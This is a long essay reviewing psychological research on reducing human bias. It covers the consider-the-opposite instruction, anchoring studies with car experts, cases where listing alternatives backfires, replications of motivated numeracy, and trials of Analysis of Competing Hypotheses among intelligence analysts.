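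Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed a broader strategy, "consider an alternative", in which people explain any plausible alternative and not just the opposite. That suits most evaluators better. A doctor who suspects pneumonia gains more from asking whether heart failure would produce the same symptoms than from imagining "not pneumonia". This work too is mainly about how people form expectations, since the topic need not be one they care about. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* cautions that people given two accounts may simply settle on a position halfway between them.

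### Sixty car experts and an old Opel

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a number that had supposedly come from a wheel of fortune. People who had considered 65% then guessed 45% on average, and those who had considered 10% guessed 25%. They had no reason to want the wheel's number to be right, so anchoring can occur without motivated reasoning.

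Anchoring is hard to remove. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Wilson and others (1996) in which offering a prize for the best estimate did not reduce it, and neither did warning people about the effect and its direction. Similarly, telling people to be fair did not reduce bias in the 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston.

Mussweiler and colleagues tried listing counterarguments instead, with 60 experienced car mechanics and dealers in Germany. An experimenter drove up to each man's workplace in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, said his girlfriend had dented it, and asked whether it was still worth repairing. He gave the car's age and mileage, and told half the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and the other half that he thought it should sell for about 5,000. The experts could inspect the car, and the prospect of a repair job gave them a reason to take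 the question seriously.

Each expert first said whether the suggested price was too high or too low. Half then gave their own estimate straight away. The experimenter told the other half that a friend had called the price too high (or too low), and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?" They answered before giving their own estimate.

| Suggested price | Average estimate, no counterarguments | Average estimate after counterarguments |
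|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Counterarguments cut the gap by two-thirds, a statistically significant reduction. The remaining gap was not quite significant, but with only 15 experts in each group, this is weak evidence that the gap had disappeared. The result is impressive given that the participants were professionals who had the car in front of them, and most had worked in the trade for more than ten years.

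The smaller gap between the two groups' estimates doesn't by itself prove that they became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if the owner sold it to a dealer and 4,500 if he bought it from one. Both group averages moved closer to 3,300, with the high group's error falling from 263 marks to 170 and the low group's from 780 to 517. The low group's average also moved closer to 4,500, but the high group's moved further away, from 937 marks too low to 1,370. The fairer standard is probably 3,300, since the experimenter had asked about selling.

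Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether the experts were only being polite, but politeness wouldn't explain why asking for counterarguments also raised estimates in the group that heard the low price. A mechanic might hesitate to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks unless asked for counterarguments, but few customers mind hearing that their car is worth more. Among experts who heard the high price, those who gave more counterarguments also tended to give lower estimates. The correlation was modest (−0.39), and the causation could run the other way, because an expert who already thinks the car is worth little will find it easy to say why 5,000 marks is too much.

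Another problem is that the experts who listed counterarguments had also heard about the friend's opinion, and the others hadn't. Some of them may have adjusted their estimates because a second person disagreed with the price, not because of the counterarguments they came up with.

### Arguments as a counterweight

A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues did not involve the friend. They asked 31 German students to estimate the chances that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next election and that the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. Before each estimate, the students considered a figure of 20% or 80%, which they believed was random. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it wouldn't, and a third listed none. The table shows average estimates in standard deviations above or below the mean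 for each question.

| Figure considered first | No arguments | Arguments for the event | Arguments against the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

Arguing for or against the event moved students' estimates in that direction, whichever figure they had seen. Students who considered 80% and then argued for the event gave the highest estimates. Those who considered 80% and argued against it gave lower estimates than those who considered 20% and argued for it, so the arguments more than offset the anchor in this comparison. Each group had only 10 or 11 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. Some students must have hoped for a particular election result, but the experiment did not separate students by political preference.

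This suggests that listing arguments against a judgment shifts the judgment in the opposite direction. That helps when the original judgment leans too far one way and the arguments correct it by about the right amount, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they will. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a note that people who correct for an influence that was never there can spoil an accurate judgment.

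The kind of argument an organisation asks for also matters. A form that tells reviewers to justify their score may push them further in the direction they already favoured. Chapman and Johnson (1999), as described by Mussweiler and colleagues, found evidence consistent with this. They asked people whether the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election was above or below the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced people's estimates of that chance if they then gave a reason agreeing with the number, or gave no reason, but had no significant influence if they gave a reason against it.

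A newer experiment found smaller and less consistent effects. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), participants rated a supplier after a high anchor. Those who also considered the opposite rated the supplier's cost at 5.75, compared with 6.21 for the others, and put the chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74%. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation and are significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Service ratings barely differed.

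### Has anyone replicated the 1984 result?

There appears to be no published direct replication of either 1984 experiment, and no meta-analysis pooling studies of the consider-the-opposite instruction. The closest is a meta-analysis by Tangen, Saeri and colleagues, which found that educational training against biases had a small average benefit. But a course that teaches people to reason better is a different treatment from one sentence of advice before a task.

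Researchers have nevertheless tended to treat the question as settled. *'Consider the Opposite'* (2020), a preregistered study of how students learn the strategy, assumes that it works and tests what kind of feedback helps them practise it.

The closest modern test gives less reason for confidence. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) is a registered report: the journal accepted the study based on its plan, before the researchers had results, so it couldn't reject the study for finding nothing. The researchers compared a control group with groups that received one of three treatments: consider-the-opposite, teaching about bias, or an attempt to change what people saw as the social norm.

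The control group showed biased assimilation, and none of the treatments significantly reduced it. The control group also showed selective exposure, a preference for reading material that agrees with one's views. The social norms treatment reduced this preference, but there was little evidence that considering the opposite or learning about bias did.

The nonsignificant result does not prove that the instruction has no effect, and the study did not exactly repeat the 1984 procedure. The instruction may work better when people apply it at every step of a structured task than when it takes another form. Still, the registered report tested the outcome that matters most here, the gap between ratings of welcome and unwelcome evidence, and did not find the improvement that made the instruction famous. The successes with car prices and overconfidence do not show that the instruction narrows this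 gap, because the people in those experiments had little reason to want a particular answer.

The current evidence for consider-the-opposite is strongest where motives are weak. For people who care about the conclusion, the main positive result is from a small 1984 experiment, and the 2023 test is evidence against the technique.

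## Why does considering alternatives sometimes fail or backfire?

Asking for counterarguments made car experts rely less on a suggested price, but in the 2023 registered report a similar instruction did not measurably help people judge evidence on subjects they had views about. Whether that is surprising depends on why the technique works when it does. Psychologists' several explanations differ on how many alternatives an evaluator should consider, who should come up with them, and whether considering them helps someone who wants a particular answer.

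### Four explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation for biased judgment is that people settle on the first account that fits and never think of the alternative. Lord, Lepper and Preston took roughly this view in 1984. If they were right, prompting people to consider an alternative should be enough to correct the bias, and a longer list of alternatives should help more than a short one.

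Another explanation is fixation. Once someone has a story in mind, the evidence seems to fit only that story until they imagine a different one. Hirt and Markman's 1995 advice to consider any plausible alternative is consistent with this explanation, but the person must be able to take the alternative seriously.

Considering alternatives can also fail because the evaluator wants a particular answer. She can follow the instruction, write down a weak alternative, reject it and carry on as before. She may even end up more confident, because she can now say that she considered the other side.

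The last explanation is that people notice how hard it was to find an alternative and treat the difficulty as evidence that their first view was right.

| Explanation | Asking for ten alternatives instead of two | Giving people alternatives | When the person wants one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Helps more | Works | Still works |
| Fixation | Adds little | Works if they are plausible | Works if she takes one seriously |
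| Motive | Makes little difference | She attacks them | Fails |
| Ease of thought | Makes things worse if ten are hard to find | Works, because she doesn't have to search | Depends on how hard the search feels |

More than one of these could be true, since an evaluator can overlook one alternative and dismiss another.

### When a hard search feels like evidence

*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) attributes the problem to how easily reasons come to mind. A person who searches for reasons against her view notices both the reasons and how easily she thought of them. People assume, usually correctly, that things come to mind easily when there are many of them. So if two objections occur to her at once, she infers that there are plenty more, but if she struggles, she infers that there are few and that her view was right.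 Trying harder to be fair can therefore backfire, because she is more likely to keep searching until she struggles.

Left to themselves, people usually stop searching before it gets difficult. Schwarz and colleagues think that is why earlier researchers missed the effect.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested the usual advice for reducing hindsight bias, which is to think of reasons why events might have gone differently. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was after learning it. In their first experiment, 56 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. These students listed either two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won, then estimated the chance that it could have. The average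 estimate was 45% after two thoughts and 24% after ten.

The second experiment used a better question, asking 79 students what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result. It also included a group who knew the outcome but listed no thoughts.

| Group | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won (rated one of the two sides) | 48% |
| Knew, listed no thoughts | 58% |
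| Knew, asked for two thoughts | 54% |
| Knew, asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

Knowing the outcome raised estimates of its likelihood by 10 points, and having to list ten alternatives doubled the increase to 20 points. Students asked for ten thoughts gave the task a median difficulty rating of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 among those asked for two. Students who found the task harder also tended to think the actual outcome had been more likely, with a correlation of 0.78.

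The evidence that listing ten thoughts made the bias worse is much stronger than the evidence that listing two reduced it. Sanna and colleagues point out that the two-thought group did not differ significantly from students who didn't know the outcome, but it also did not differ significantly from students who knew the outcome and listed no thoughts. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

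Few students can have cared who won this war, so the technique can backfire even when people have no motive.

The feeling of difficulty in producing a long list of thoughts seems to matter in its own right, even if the later thoughts are also worse. Schwarz and colleagues support this with other experiments. In one, people who wrote the lists were influenced less by a long list than by a short one, while people who only read someone else's list were influenced more by a long one, so the content of the long lists was still persuasive. In another, everyone listed five thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have gone differently, but some did so while contracting the brow muscle, which gives a feeling of effort. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that those who contracted it rated the known outcome as more likely.

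The car experts in Mussweiler and colleagues' experiment showed the reverse pattern, since those who gave more counterarguments tended to move further from the high price. But nobody had told them how many to give, so they could stop when they ran out, and those who gave more were probably the ones who found it easy.

### When is a hard search really evidence?

A reviewer who struggles to find objections to her view can reasonably become more confident in it, but how much more depends on how many objections she was looking for. To use invented numbers, suppose she would struggle to find *two* good objections 60% of the time if her view is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 3, so if she starts at 50% and struggles, she should rise to 75%. Almost everyone struggles to find *ten*, so suppose the chances are 95% if she is right and 90% if she is wrong. The ratio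 is then about 1.06, and she should rise only to 51%. People go wrong when they treat difficulty finding ten objections as if it were difficulty finding two.

A reviewer may also struggle because she doesn't know the subject well. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment on the 2000 American presidential election in which the researchers suggested this explanation to some participants. The day before the vote, participants predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by about 5 points. He won it by 0.3 but lost the presidency. Five weeks later, after Gore conceded, people who only had to recall their prediction remembered a lead of 0.6 points, as did people who first listed 12 ways Gore could have won. A third group also listed 12 ways, but the researchers then remarked that the task was extremely difficult and that perhaps only people with a good knowledge of politics could complete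 it. This group remembered predicting a lead of 7.5 points but had actually predicted 4.7.

So the remark stopped people from reading the difficulty as evidence against Gore's chances, but their memories then erred in the opposite direction. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, which first reported the experiment, states in its summary that listing 12 thoughts increased hindsight bias. The election figures show no increase, so in this case a long list didn't help, but it did no harm.

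### Short lists for students and market analysts

Schwarz and colleagues also review studies in which people had some stake in the answer. Four weeks before their first exam, students in a psychology course were more optimistic about how it would go than classmates asked a few minutes before it. Listing three reasons why they might fail lowered their optimism to their classmates' level, but listing twelve did not. The same students predicted that they would finish studying 4.4 days before the exam, while those asked at the last minute said they had finished 0.3 days before. Again, listing three reasons for failure made the predictions more realistic, but listing twelve did not.

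Schwarz and colleagues describe a similar result among professional market analysts, from a study by Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006). The analysts read about a company's plans. Some listed two ways the plans might fail, some listed twelve, and some listed none. Listing two made the analysts less optimistic, but listing twelve did not.

These results count against the strongest version of the motive explanation. The students must have hoped to do well, and a short list still lowered their expectations. But hoping to pass an exam differs from defending a political conviction, and an over-optimistic student soon learns from her grade that she was wrong.

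Schwarz and colleagues propose that the difficulty of thinking of alternatives explains the mixed record of consider-the-opposite in general. They cite a meta-analysis's conclusion that efforts to reduce hindsight bias "have generally been unsuccessful". Their proposal is plausible, but they concede that almost none of the earlier studies reported the details needed to check it. It also does little to explain what happens when a person finds an alternative easily and doesn't like it.

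### Arguing with the alternative

According to *Their Economy and Our Health*, Taber and Lodge (2006) found that the resistance to unwelcome arguments described by Edwards and Smith also occurs in politics. Both Democrats and Republicans disparaged the other party's arguments on issues such as affirmative action and looked for evidence to support their own party's claims. These findings concern arguments people encounter, not alternatives they have to think of themselves. Still, someone told to consider a rival interpretation also faces an unwelcome argument, and may resist it in the same way.

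An evaluator who comes up with her own alternative can make the task easier by choosing one she knows how to refute. Suppose a reviewer hopes that a drug works and has to name a rival interpretation of a successful trial. She writes that the result might be due to chance, notes that it was statistically significant, and moves on. This satisfies the instruction but could not have changed her verdict. If she had written instead that the sickest patients might have dropped out of the treatment group, she would have had to find out how many patients dropped out and why, and that could have changed her verdict.

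Considering an alternative may be more likely to backfire when replies to it come to mind easily. Schwarz and colleagues report that people hold an attitude more confidently after listing a few arguments for it than after listing many. A reviewer who raises a weak objection to her own view and quickly thinks of two replies may feel that she could think of many more.

If people use their reasoning to defend what they want to believe, those who reason best should be the most biased. Researchers have argued over this prediction for a decade.

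### Are better reasoners more biased?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, found that political disagreement over the same data was greatest among the people who were best with numbers. They called this pattern motivated numeracy. The participants had to interpret a table that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example:

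| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In this invented table, the cities with gun control did better, because crime fell in 25% of them (75 out of 298) and in only 16% of the cities without it (21 out of 128). Gun control looks bad at first glance because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had it. That is far more than the 75 where crime fell, and also more than the 107 cities without gun control where crime rose.

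Kahan and colleagues gave tables of this kind to 1,111 American adults. Some saw a table about a skin cream, and others saw one about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the correct answer was sometimes welcome and sometimes unwelcome to each political side. Overall, 59% got the answer wrong.

When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. When the data were about a handgun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose side the data supported were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The two gaps differed by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the real difference could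 have been small.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that everyone starts with the quick, wrong reading and stops there if it suits them. If it doesn't, people who are good with numbers look again and find the correct reading, while others are less able to. On this account, numerate people can consider a different interpretation but do so only when they dislike the first one. That is close to the fault that consider-the-opposite is meant to correct.

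### Attempts to replicate motivated numeracy

Other researchers often failed to find the effect. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported that they had not replicated it while testing a debiasing strategy. A post by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), a research group associated with Kahan, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Gelman (2018), in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, reproduces an email in which Kahan complained that Ballarini and Sloman's study differed from his in sample size and in how widely participants varied in numeracy and ideology. His complaint was reasonable, because showing that one gap is larger than another takes many more people than showing that a gap exists, and a sample with few highly numerate people provides little evidence about them.

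Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a test to meet this objection. Of the earlier independent replications, they counted one as a success, six as failures and three as mixed. Such counts depend partly on the reviewer's judgment, since they class *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, whereas *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect. In one of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people were given similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and there were no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans on any topic.

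Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a representative panel of Americans and tested them with the original study's numbers on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more likely to read it correctly, but the estimated benefit of numeracy was almost exactly the same whether or not the answer suited their politics.

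On gun control, the original topic, the results even tended in the opposite direction. The political gap was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, though the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence on the question, and it makes it unlikely that good reasoners are generally more biased, though it doesn't show that they are less biased. The 9-point gap between welcome and unwelcome results was about the same at every level of numeracy, and it fell only to 8 points after the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the topic. Background knowledge also hardly justifies the gap, because people were asked what the table showed, which had a right answer. An organisation that hires evaluators who are better with numbers should therefore expect fewer mistakes overall, but not expect the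 gap to close.

### What happens when people have time to think

Numerate people differ from others in many ways, so even a perfect replication of Kahan's result would not show that reasoning itself causes bias. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, varied how much people could think. In two studies with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans, participants rated their agreement with arguments for and against human-caused climate change from 0 to 100. Some had unlimited time, while others had 28 seconds, about the average time needed to read an argument, and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time.

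When people had time to think freely, their agreement with arguments against climate change moved further towards what they already believed. People who believed in climate change agreed with these arguments about 8 points less, and people who did not believe in it agreed 10 to 13 points more. Agreement with arguments for climate change hardly changed.

The effect of thinking depended on people's prior beliefs rather than their party. Republicans who believed in climate change became more critical of the arguments against it when they had time to think, just as other believers did. Once Bago and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs, thinking did not increase the influence of party, contrary to the theory of motivated numeracy.

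People may have been defending their beliefs, or they may have been sensibly checking new claims against what they knew. Bago and colleagues concede that their results fit both explanations but prefer the second, partly because thinking made more difference for unfamiliar arguments, and they expect people to have stronger beliefs to defend when they know the arguments well. This is only weak support, because someone who has heard an argument before may already have a rebuttal and need no extra time to think of one.

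A talk at the June 2025 Budapest conference of SIPS, a society that works to improve research methods in psychology, announced a replication of Bago and colleagues' study. SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025) describes a plan to repeat the study with less biased sampling and then extend it by manipulating people's motives directly, but it presents no results. It also summarises the original as suggesting that elaborate reasoning enhances motivated reasoning, which is not what Bago and colleagues concluded. The extension should be more useful than the repetition, because neither the original nor an exact repetition can show whether people are defending a belief or using it sensibly.

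These studies show how people use extra time without instructions, including any instruction to consider an alternative. With more time, participants who rejected climate change moved further from the scientific consensus. Giving evaluators longer deadlines is therefore not a substitute for giving them a rival interpretation.

### How to ask for alternatives

These results favour asking for two or three alternatives and letting the evaluator stop there. Almost anyone would struggle to fill ten empty rows on a form, and she may take the difficulty as a sign that her first answer was right. She can add rows if she has more to say.

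The alternatives should also be plausible. This advice rests more on theory than on experiments, but a weak alternative is unlikely to make anyone doubt the favoured explanation, and a motivated person can easily dismiss it. One way to discourage weak answers is to ask how probable the evidence would be if the alternative were true. The reviewer who wrote "chance" would have to admit that chance rarely produces such a result, and anyone reading her form could see that she had chosen an easy target. The reviewer who wrote that the sickest patients dropped out would have to look at the dropouts to judge how likely the result would be under that explanation.

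Evaluators should also get help in finding alternatives, such as a list of common problems or suggestions from a colleague who knows the field. This can bring up alternatives they would have overlooked, and it spares them the difficult search that made the ten-thought lists backfire. People who read someone else's list were influenced more by a long list than a short one, so evaluators may be able to consider more alternatives when someone else supplies them. But someone who dislikes a supplied alternative can still try to refute it.

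## Do tables of competing hypotheses make analysts less biased?

Intelligence agencies already teach something close to asking an evaluator for a few plausible alternatives and how probable the evidence would be under each. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in a 1999 book. He worried that analysts settle on a favourite hypothesis, rely on the evidence that supports it, and don't change their minds enough when that evidence turns out to be bad.

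The method spread after official reviews linked the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq to intelligence failures. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) report in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that a 2004 US law required structured techniques of this kind in intelligence work. They add that a US government handbook described ACH as "highly effective" for large amounts of data without citing evidence.

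### The eight steps

In the version that Mandel and colleagues tested, the analyst does the following.

1. List all the hypotheses. They should exclude each other and preferably cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Work along each row, rating how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
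4. Remove items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the *negative* ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name things to watch for that would support or undermine them.

The third step is the one that should reduce bias. Suppose an analyst believes that a factory makes weapons, and a photograph shows lorries arriving at night. She might take this as support. If she works along the row, she also has to ask whether lorries would arrive at a fertiliser plant at night. If they would, the photograph is little help in choosing between the two explanations, and she can remove it at the next step.

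The fifth step is harder to defend because it ignores all the evidence that supports a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that it comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is about a particular case, and a single report rarely refutes it. In their example, five items get ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. ACH favours the second, which has almost no support, because its only negative rating is −1 rather than −2.

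### How counting can mislead

Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely at first, and the analyst has three independent items of evidence. (The numbers are invented.)

| Item | Likelihood ratio for A over B | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | A |
| Second | 0.8 | A |
| Third | 10 | B |

Two items count against A and only one against B, so an analyst who counts items will choose B. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on A are 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%. Rating the third item −2 and the others −1 only produces a tie. To match Bayes' rule, an analyst who adds up scores should use the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which give the third item about ten times the weight of either of the others.

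Analysts who agree about the evidence can also reach different conclusions because some use the bottom of the scale more readily than others. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more heavily against B. All three give A a total of −5. The first rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, and gets a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, so rates each item −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B. The paper accidentally swaps the first and third analysts' conclusions, but this doesn't affect its argument.

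### Weighted versions

Defenders of ACH can reply that weighted versions avoid such crude counting. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe the scoring used in a common software tool. The analyst rates each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low. A "very inconsistent" rating lowers a hypothesis's score by 4 points if the item is high on both, while an "inconsistent" rating lowers it by only half a point if the item is low on both.

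In one of their examples, weighting the evidence reverses the result of a simple count. Investigators want to know whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist. A background check suggests he is probably a street artist, and an informant of unknown reliability says the same, but a completely reliable informant says he is a gang member. Two items count against gang member and one against street artist, so a simple count favors street artist. With the example's weights, gang member loses 2.5 points and street artist loses 4, so gang member ranks higher. Bayes' rule also favors gang member, with a probability of about 84% if the background check is right with probability 0.75, the first informant with 0.55 and the second with 0.95.

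Weighting the evidence doesn't correct for dependence between items. Suppose two reports each favour a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 3, but both come from the same informant. If the second report adds nothing to the first, a hypothesis that started at 50% should rise to 75%. An analyst who gives each report its own row and treats them as independent will count the same information twice and reach 90%. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier experiment they ran with a third researcher, in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse, apparently because users saw a repeating pattern and copied it.

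A weighted table also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. And ACH doesn't define "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence. Mandel and colleagues say a British defence handbook is clearer because it tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is what they need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

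### The explosion on the USS Iowa

An early experiment on ACH by Folker (1999) had mixed results, since the method helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, ran the first direct test of whether it reduces confirmation bias. (A journal published the study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, so later researchers usually cite it under his name.)

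The participants were 24 employees of a large research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They all read about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others.

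Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the hypotheses according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers ordered the evidence so that early items favoured the ramming and sabotage hypotheses, but by the end the friction hypothesis had the least evidence against it. Half the participants did an ACH tutorial and rated each item in a table as they read it. The other half read everything first and rated the items afterwards.

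If ACH stops people from sticking with their first idea, its users should have moved towards friction. Their average confidence in friction rose from 23 points to 32, while the other group's fell from 30 to 29. But individuals varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant, and both groups still gave ramming the most points at the end.

Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the correlation between people's confidence in a hypothesis after one round and how favourable to it they rated the next round's evidence. The correlation was 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the other group, which was not a significant difference. People mistook clear evidence for a hypothesis as evidence against it, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Instead, they gave more weight to evidence for the hypothesis they already believed. The correlations could partly reflect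 background knowledge about ships rather than bias.

The results looked quite different when the researchers divided people by experience.

| Participants | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Analysis experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH seems to have greatly reduced the bias among novices but had no effect on analysts, the people it was designed for. The difference among novices is the best result for ACH in any of these trials, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had not set out to recruit analysts, so they can't have planned to compare them with novices when they designed the study. They also treated each person's data on nine correlations as nine independent observations, so 12 novices counted as 108, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

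### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran a stronger trial with 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half to take their half-day ACH course before the task and half to take it afterwards. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) is a later study of the same analysts' written workings, so the two papers report the same trial.

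The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the population was 5% Acanda, 20% Bango, 30% Conda and 45% Dengo. They also had 12 clues about him, such as his age group and his languages, and knew what percentage of each tribe matched each clue. If the clues are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% respectively, so he was most likely a Conda.

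| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error for each tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Final conclusion matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

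Both groups did badly. For comparison, random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points, and picking a tribe at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The probabilities analysts gave to the separate tribes added up to far more than 100%, but the probabilities they gave to the man coming from a friendly or a hostile tribe added up to almost exactly 100%. Listing more hypotheses and judging them one at a time can therefore introduce a new error, in which the probabilities total more than 100%.

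The ACH group did worse on both the sum of the probabilities and the average error, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mandel and colleagues still conclude that ACH had a small harmful effect on some measures. The likely range for the difference in error ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so ACH is unlikely to have helped much on this task, though the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

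ACH did help analysts see which clues were useful, and the effect was large and significant. But the ACH users who judged the clues best were hardly more accurate about the tribes than other ACH users. In the control group, people who judged the clues better also tended to give better probabilities. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows makes analysts think about each clue, but that the method gives them only a crude sum for combining the clues.

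The procedure can rank the tribes wrongly in this task. An analyst who used all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the population shares would make Acanda the favourite, at 36% to Conda's 33%, although Acanda is the least likely tribe because so few people belong to it. An analyst might also score a clue −2 if only 10% of a tribe would match the man and −1 if a larger share below half would. Acanda, Bango and Conda would then tie on −7, and Dengo, the second most likely tribe, would come last on −9. Other scoring choices would give other totals, but ties were common in practice. Of the 25 analysts in the ACH group, 20 gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 3 of the 16 in the control group who ranked the tribes.

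### Did they follow the method?

Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's main rule and chose a tribe using the inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues consider adding up both sides an improvement on the official rule, because it uses all the information. Only one analyst applied the rating scale consistently across all 12 clues, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own revised table.

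The trial tested what an agency gets when it sends analysts on a half-day ACH course, and that matters more to anyone deciding whether to pay for one than how ACH performs as Heuer designed it. A defender could still say that the trial didn't test Heuer's design, but agencies also depart from it. According to Dhami and colleagues, the British defence handbook has analysts score how likely each item would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so supporting evidence counts after all.

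A more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied the hypotheses. All 25 untrained analysts identified all four tribes, so ACH could not have helped anyone think of a possibility they would have missed. Mandel and colleagues see no compelling reason to expect a method that fails on a tidy problem to succeed on a messy one. That is a fair reply about combining evidence, but not about finding hypotheses, which is hard only when the problem is messy. If ACH is useful, it may be because its first step makes an analyst write down a second explanation. None of these trials tested that step separately.

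### Trials closer to real investigations

Real intelligence reports rarely come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on evidence of doubtful quality. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six graffiti cases like the one above, which used terms such as "highly likely" and standard ratings of informants' reliability. About half used the weighted version of ACH after a one-slide introduction and received further instructions as they worked.

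These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers asked participants beforehand what probability they attached to each term, then calculated what each person should conclude from her own answers. This measures how consistently people reason rather than how accurate they are.

ACH did not significantly change how far people's probability estimates were from the calculated probabilities. The average gap was about 31 percentage points. Both groups also changed their minds too little. After the researchers adjusted people's estimates to add up to 100%, the estimates were on average only 13 points from 50%, while the calculated probabilities were 33 points from it.

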